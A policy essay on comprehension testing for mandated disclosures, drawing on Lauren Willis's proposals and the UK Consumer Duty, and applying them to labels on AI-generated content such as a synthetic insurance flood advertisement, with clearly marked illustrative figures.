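Overdraft fees on American debit cards are one of the main examples. In CFPB data, the median purchase or withdrawal that led to a fee was $24, and the median fee was $34. Banks have to disclose the fee, yet over half of those who had paid one didn't believe they had opted in to the overdraft service. Willis suggests a standard under which at least 80% of customers who pay a fee would have to know, when they decide on the purchase, that the fee exists and how much it is.

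Independent testers would survey a random sample of customers who had just paid an overdraft fee. They would ask which recent transaction had overdrawn the account and how much the bank had charged. A bank that missed the target might have to refund fees, while one that beat it could wait longer for its next test. Banks could try to meet the target with text messages, warnings at the checkout or a simpler fee. They might also stop charging the fee, since one industry consultant predicted that a warning before every overdraft would "effectively kill overdraft services".

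The companies would pay the testers, but Willis wants testers assigned at random so that a tester can't win business by being lenient.

The tests would also have to continue after a product's launch. Before American regulators allow a medicine to be sold without a prescription, the manufacturer has to check that ordinary buyers use it properly. In the study for ibuprofen, fewer than 8% exceeded the daily dose. But in a later survey about non-prescription medicines, a third of Americans said they took more than the recommended dose. These figures are a reason to distrust a single test before launch, although they don't measure a decline in proper use, since they cover different medicines and were collected by different methods. Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension* reproduces the abstract of a related article, in which Willis argues that once marketing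 begins, companies will get around even disclosures that did well in experiments.

An early numerical standard came from the FTC's 1973 settlement with the makers of Hawaiian Punch, whose advertising had suggested that the drink was mostly fruit juice. The company had to keep educating consumers until 67% of all fruit-drink consumers, 80% of prospective customers or 95% of recent buyers knew that it contained less than 20% juice. The company added a line about the juice content to the packaging and took ten years to reach the 67% target. Even then, only about 70% of recent buyers knew. Willis points out that the company had little reason to hurry, because the only penalty for missing the targets was having to keep educating consumers.

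### The UK's Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has required financial firms' communications to be "likely to be understood" and to equip customers to make properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test communications before sending them, monitor their effects afterwards and correct any problems. Testing matters most when a message reaches many people or when misunderstanding it could cause serious harm.

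The Duty differs from Willis's proposal in two important ways. It sets no pass mark, and firms can test their own communications.

For its March 2026 review, *Consumer understanding*, the FCA surveyed 38 firms about how they were meeting these requirements. One firm tested all its new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances and rewrote them until these customers recalled at least 80% of the key points. A smaller firm phoned customers after a sale to check that they knew their monthly payments, the length of the agreement and what to do if they fell behind.

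Other firms had much weaker evidence. Several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood, which the FCA considers unreliable. Some said they had tested their communications but could provide little evidence of it. The FCA also saw little sign that all firms checked results separately for different groups of customers. The review doesn't report how many firms had each problem, so we can't tell from it how common good testing is.

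One small firm asked three to five customers every fortnight to read back key parts of its policy. Tests this small are a good way to find confusing wording, but they can't establish how many customers understand the policy. Even if all five people in a test got everything right, the true comprehension rate could be as low as 55%.

The FCA's *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation paper from June, credits the Duty with better interest rates on savings, worth an estimated £4 billion a year to consumers. This benefit comes from better prices and isn't evidence of better understanding. The paper also proposes narrowing the Duty's scope because some firms, especially in wholesale markets, had applied it more widely than the FCA intended. The FCA has promised to review whether the Duty is delivering its intended benefits.

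### Why separate compliance rates mislead

Without a test of understanding, an auditor has to estimate how many people a label informs by multiplying the rates for each step:

informed share = coverage × visibility × noticing × understanding

Each rate covers only the labels that passed the previous step. The noticing rate, for example, is the share of visible labels that people notice.

The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues provides figures for the first two steps. Labels covered 33% of the deepfakes from risk-related searches, and 60% of the AI labels on Instagram were directly visible. So at most 20% of the relevant items carry a label that people can see without a tap. If people notice half of those labels and understand 70% of the ones they notice, the informed share is 0.33 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 7%.

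This is an illustration, not an estimate for any platform. The 33% comes from deepfakes on four platforms, the 60% comes from all kinds of labelled posts on one, and the last two figures are assumptions. But the example shows how badly separate rates can mislead. The four rates average 53%, so a reader who saw them side by side might think the labels informed about half of viewers.

The calculation also shows which improvement would help most:

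| Step raised to 100% | Informed share |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Coverage | 21% |
| Visibility | 12% |
| Noticing | 14% |
| Understanding | 10% |

In this example, a company would gain less from perfecting the wording of its labels than from moving every label out of the post description.

An auditor has to know exactly what each rate measures. Suppose researchers find that people notice 30% of all labels, including the hidden ones. That figure already reflects the fact that only 60% of labels are visible, so multiplying it by 60% would count the hidden labels twice and give an informed share of 4% instead of 7%. The rates can also affect one another. If a platform doubled its coverage, but people became so used to the labels that the proportion they noticed fell by half, the informed share would stay at 7%.

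### A comprehension test for an AI label

An authority could apply Willis's approach to the insurance company's synthetic flood advertisement. An independent tester would recruit a random sample of adults who use the platform where the advertisement runs. Each person would scroll through a realistic feed containing the advertisement, some genuine flood footage and ordinary posts. The tester wouldn't mention labels beforehand.

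Afterwards, participants would answer a question about several of the videos, such as "Did a camera record this flood?" Half would get the reverse question, "Was this flood made with AI?" Willis recommends reversing some questions and adding control questions about things the company doesn't do, so that people can't score well by always giving the same answer. In this test, the genuine footage would be the control.

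The tester would randomly divide participants into three groups. One would see the advertisement without a label, another with the company's label, and the third with a reference label, a plain, prominent design the authority had chosen. The unlabelled group would show how many people recognise the flood as synthetic without a label. Leaving the label off a live advertisement could breach Article 50, so this group would have to be volunteers using a mock feed, and the tester would tell them the truth at the end.

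The authority could set the pass mark for the company's label at 80% of the improvement that the reference label achieves. It could also fail any label that reduced correct answers about the genuine footage by more than five percentage points, since such a label would make people suspicious of footage in general.

People with low digital literacy need a separate result. The tester would identify them with a short skills test, because people may misjudge their own ability, and would recruit extra participants from this group. These made-up results show why:

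| | All adults: right about the synthetic flood | Adults with low digital literacy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 40% | 25% |
| Reference label | 75% | 55% |
| Company's label | 69% | 34% |
| Company's improvement, as a share of the reference label's | 83% | 30% |

The company's label passes the test among adults as a whole but clearly fails among those with low digital literacy, perhaps because it uses an abbreviation that only experienced users recognise.

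With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the company's overall improvement of 29 points would run from about 22 to 36. The pass mark is 28, so the authority would be wise to order a larger test before relying on a result this close. The separate sample of adults with low digital literacy matters even more. If they made up 15% of adults, an ordinary group of 400 would include only 60 of them, and the interval for their 9-point improvement would run from −7 to 25 points. That range includes the 24 points the label needed, so the test could not show whether the label had fallen short.

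This test starts with a labelled advertisement, so the authority would have to check separately whether the company labels all its synthetic advertisements. To test a whole platform, the tester could draw AI-made posts at random, whether labelled or not, so that the result would also reflect how many of them are labelled.

### Coaching, outside influences, cost and arbitrary pass marks

A company might coach people to pass the test. Willis isn't very worried about this, because a company that publishes the answers is also teaching its customers the facts. The danger is a badly designed test that people can pass without learning anything. When regulators first measured pollution at ground level, some factories built taller smokestacks, which lowered the readings without reducing emissions. The equivalent for AI labels would be a campaign telling people that any dramatic video is probably fake.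 Viewers would then correctly identify the insurer's flood as fake, but the control footage would reveal that they thought genuine floods were fake too. A company could also make its label more prominent only during testing, so testers should use the version in circulation and give no warning.

People's understanding also depends on their education, the news and other companies' labels. In one survey that Willis cites, over three-quarters of Facebook users said they had never read the terms of service, yet most understood 21 of the 25 privacy terms. A simple comprehension score would credit or blame a company for understanding that it hadn't influenced. Comparing results with the unlabelled group largely solves this problem. Companies also influence understanding more than they may admit. In an experiment with advertisements for windows, people interpreted "save up to 47%" the same way as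 "save 47%", and small print giving the true average of 25% didn't correct the misunderstanding. The advertiser could have avoided it by dropping the claim.

A harder version of this objection is that people may overlook the insurer's label because they have seen thousands of pointless ones from other companies. They would overlook the reference label for the same reason, so the comparison would still be fair to the insurer. But the insurer could then pass even if both labels informed very few people.

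The cost would fall most heavily on small companies, because the sample needed hardly depends on the number of customers. To measure a comprehension rate to within five percentage points, a company with two million customers has to survey about 385, and one with 2,000 still has to survey about 320. Willis suggests that regulators exempt small companies or pay for their tests, and use results from large companies to improve the rules for everyone. For AI labels, a cheaper solution is to let small advertisers copy the wording, size, position and duration of a design that has already passed, without a new test. They would still have to check that the label was readable against their own video.

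Any pass mark, including the 80% in this example, is partly arbitrary. Willis replies that the law already relies on such numbers without explaining them. The FDA has approved drugs for non-prescription sale when 5% of people wrongly chose them for themselves and refused when 24% did, but gave no rationale for either figure. American courts have accepted false-advertising claims when as few as 15% of surveyed consumers were deceived, and have treated 7.5% as too few. A rule that only requires a notice also tolerates some level of misunderstanding, but nobody has to state or defend that level.

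Comparing a label with the best available design makes the pass mark less arbitrary but can set it too low. Willis notes that even in a laboratory, only about 40% of people could use American regulators' model privacy notice to compare two banks correctly. The authority would still have to decide how much misunderstanding is acceptable, and it could reasonably be stricter about a fake evacuation warning than about an AI-generated beach in a holiday advertisement.

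### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect most of these efforts to fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a short essay about their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". On this view, better tests would measure the failure more precisely but would not prevent it.

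*TMI?*, Ryan Bubb's 2015 review of the book, summarises their reasons. People dislike making decisions and sensibly avoid reading about most of them. Many lack the reading or number skills that disclosures demand. Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing, and the prominent judge Richard Posner admitted to signing the papers for a home loan without reading them. Simplifying the documents doesn't help much, in their view, because the decisions themselves are complicated. Lawmakers also keep adding disclosures because they seem harmless, and each new one takes attention from the rest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that some disclosures improve understanding, but not enough for people to make good decisions.

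In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) would largely abandon mandated disclosure. They urge policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and what kind of response would help.

Bubb finds much of this convincing but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and thinks researchers should test which disclosures work. Some work without teaching people facts. When Starbucks displayed calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories. More customers did mention calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice, so the numbers may just have reminded them to care. But such a reminder doesn't help a rule meant to inform people.

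Bubb also warns against judging such influence by its average effect. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets tend to raise people's estimates of the risks of smoking. In the survey data Bubb analysed, 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from a smoking-related illness, so a picture that raised everyone's estimate slightly would make those smokers more accurate but the other 58.5% less accurate. Labels that make people more suspicious of every video have the same flaw.

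The argument about complexity applies much less to AI labels than to mortgages. A mortgage borrower has to weigh interest rates, penalties and monthly payments, while an AI label conveys one fact in a few words. In experiments, most people who read a short, plain label seem to have understood that AI was involved. The argument about accumulation is more serious, because AI labels compete with other disclosures for people's attention.

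Willis offers comprehension standards to critics who ask what should replace failed disclosures, but doesn't assume that companies can always meet them. If a company with a strong incentive to explain a product still can't make customers understand it, a regulator's standard notice is unlikely to do better, and the regulator has good evidence for restricting the product instead. For AI content, the equivalent evidence would be that most viewers took a certain kind of deepfake for real even when it carried the reference label. An authority could then justify requiring platforms to remove deepfakes of that kind.
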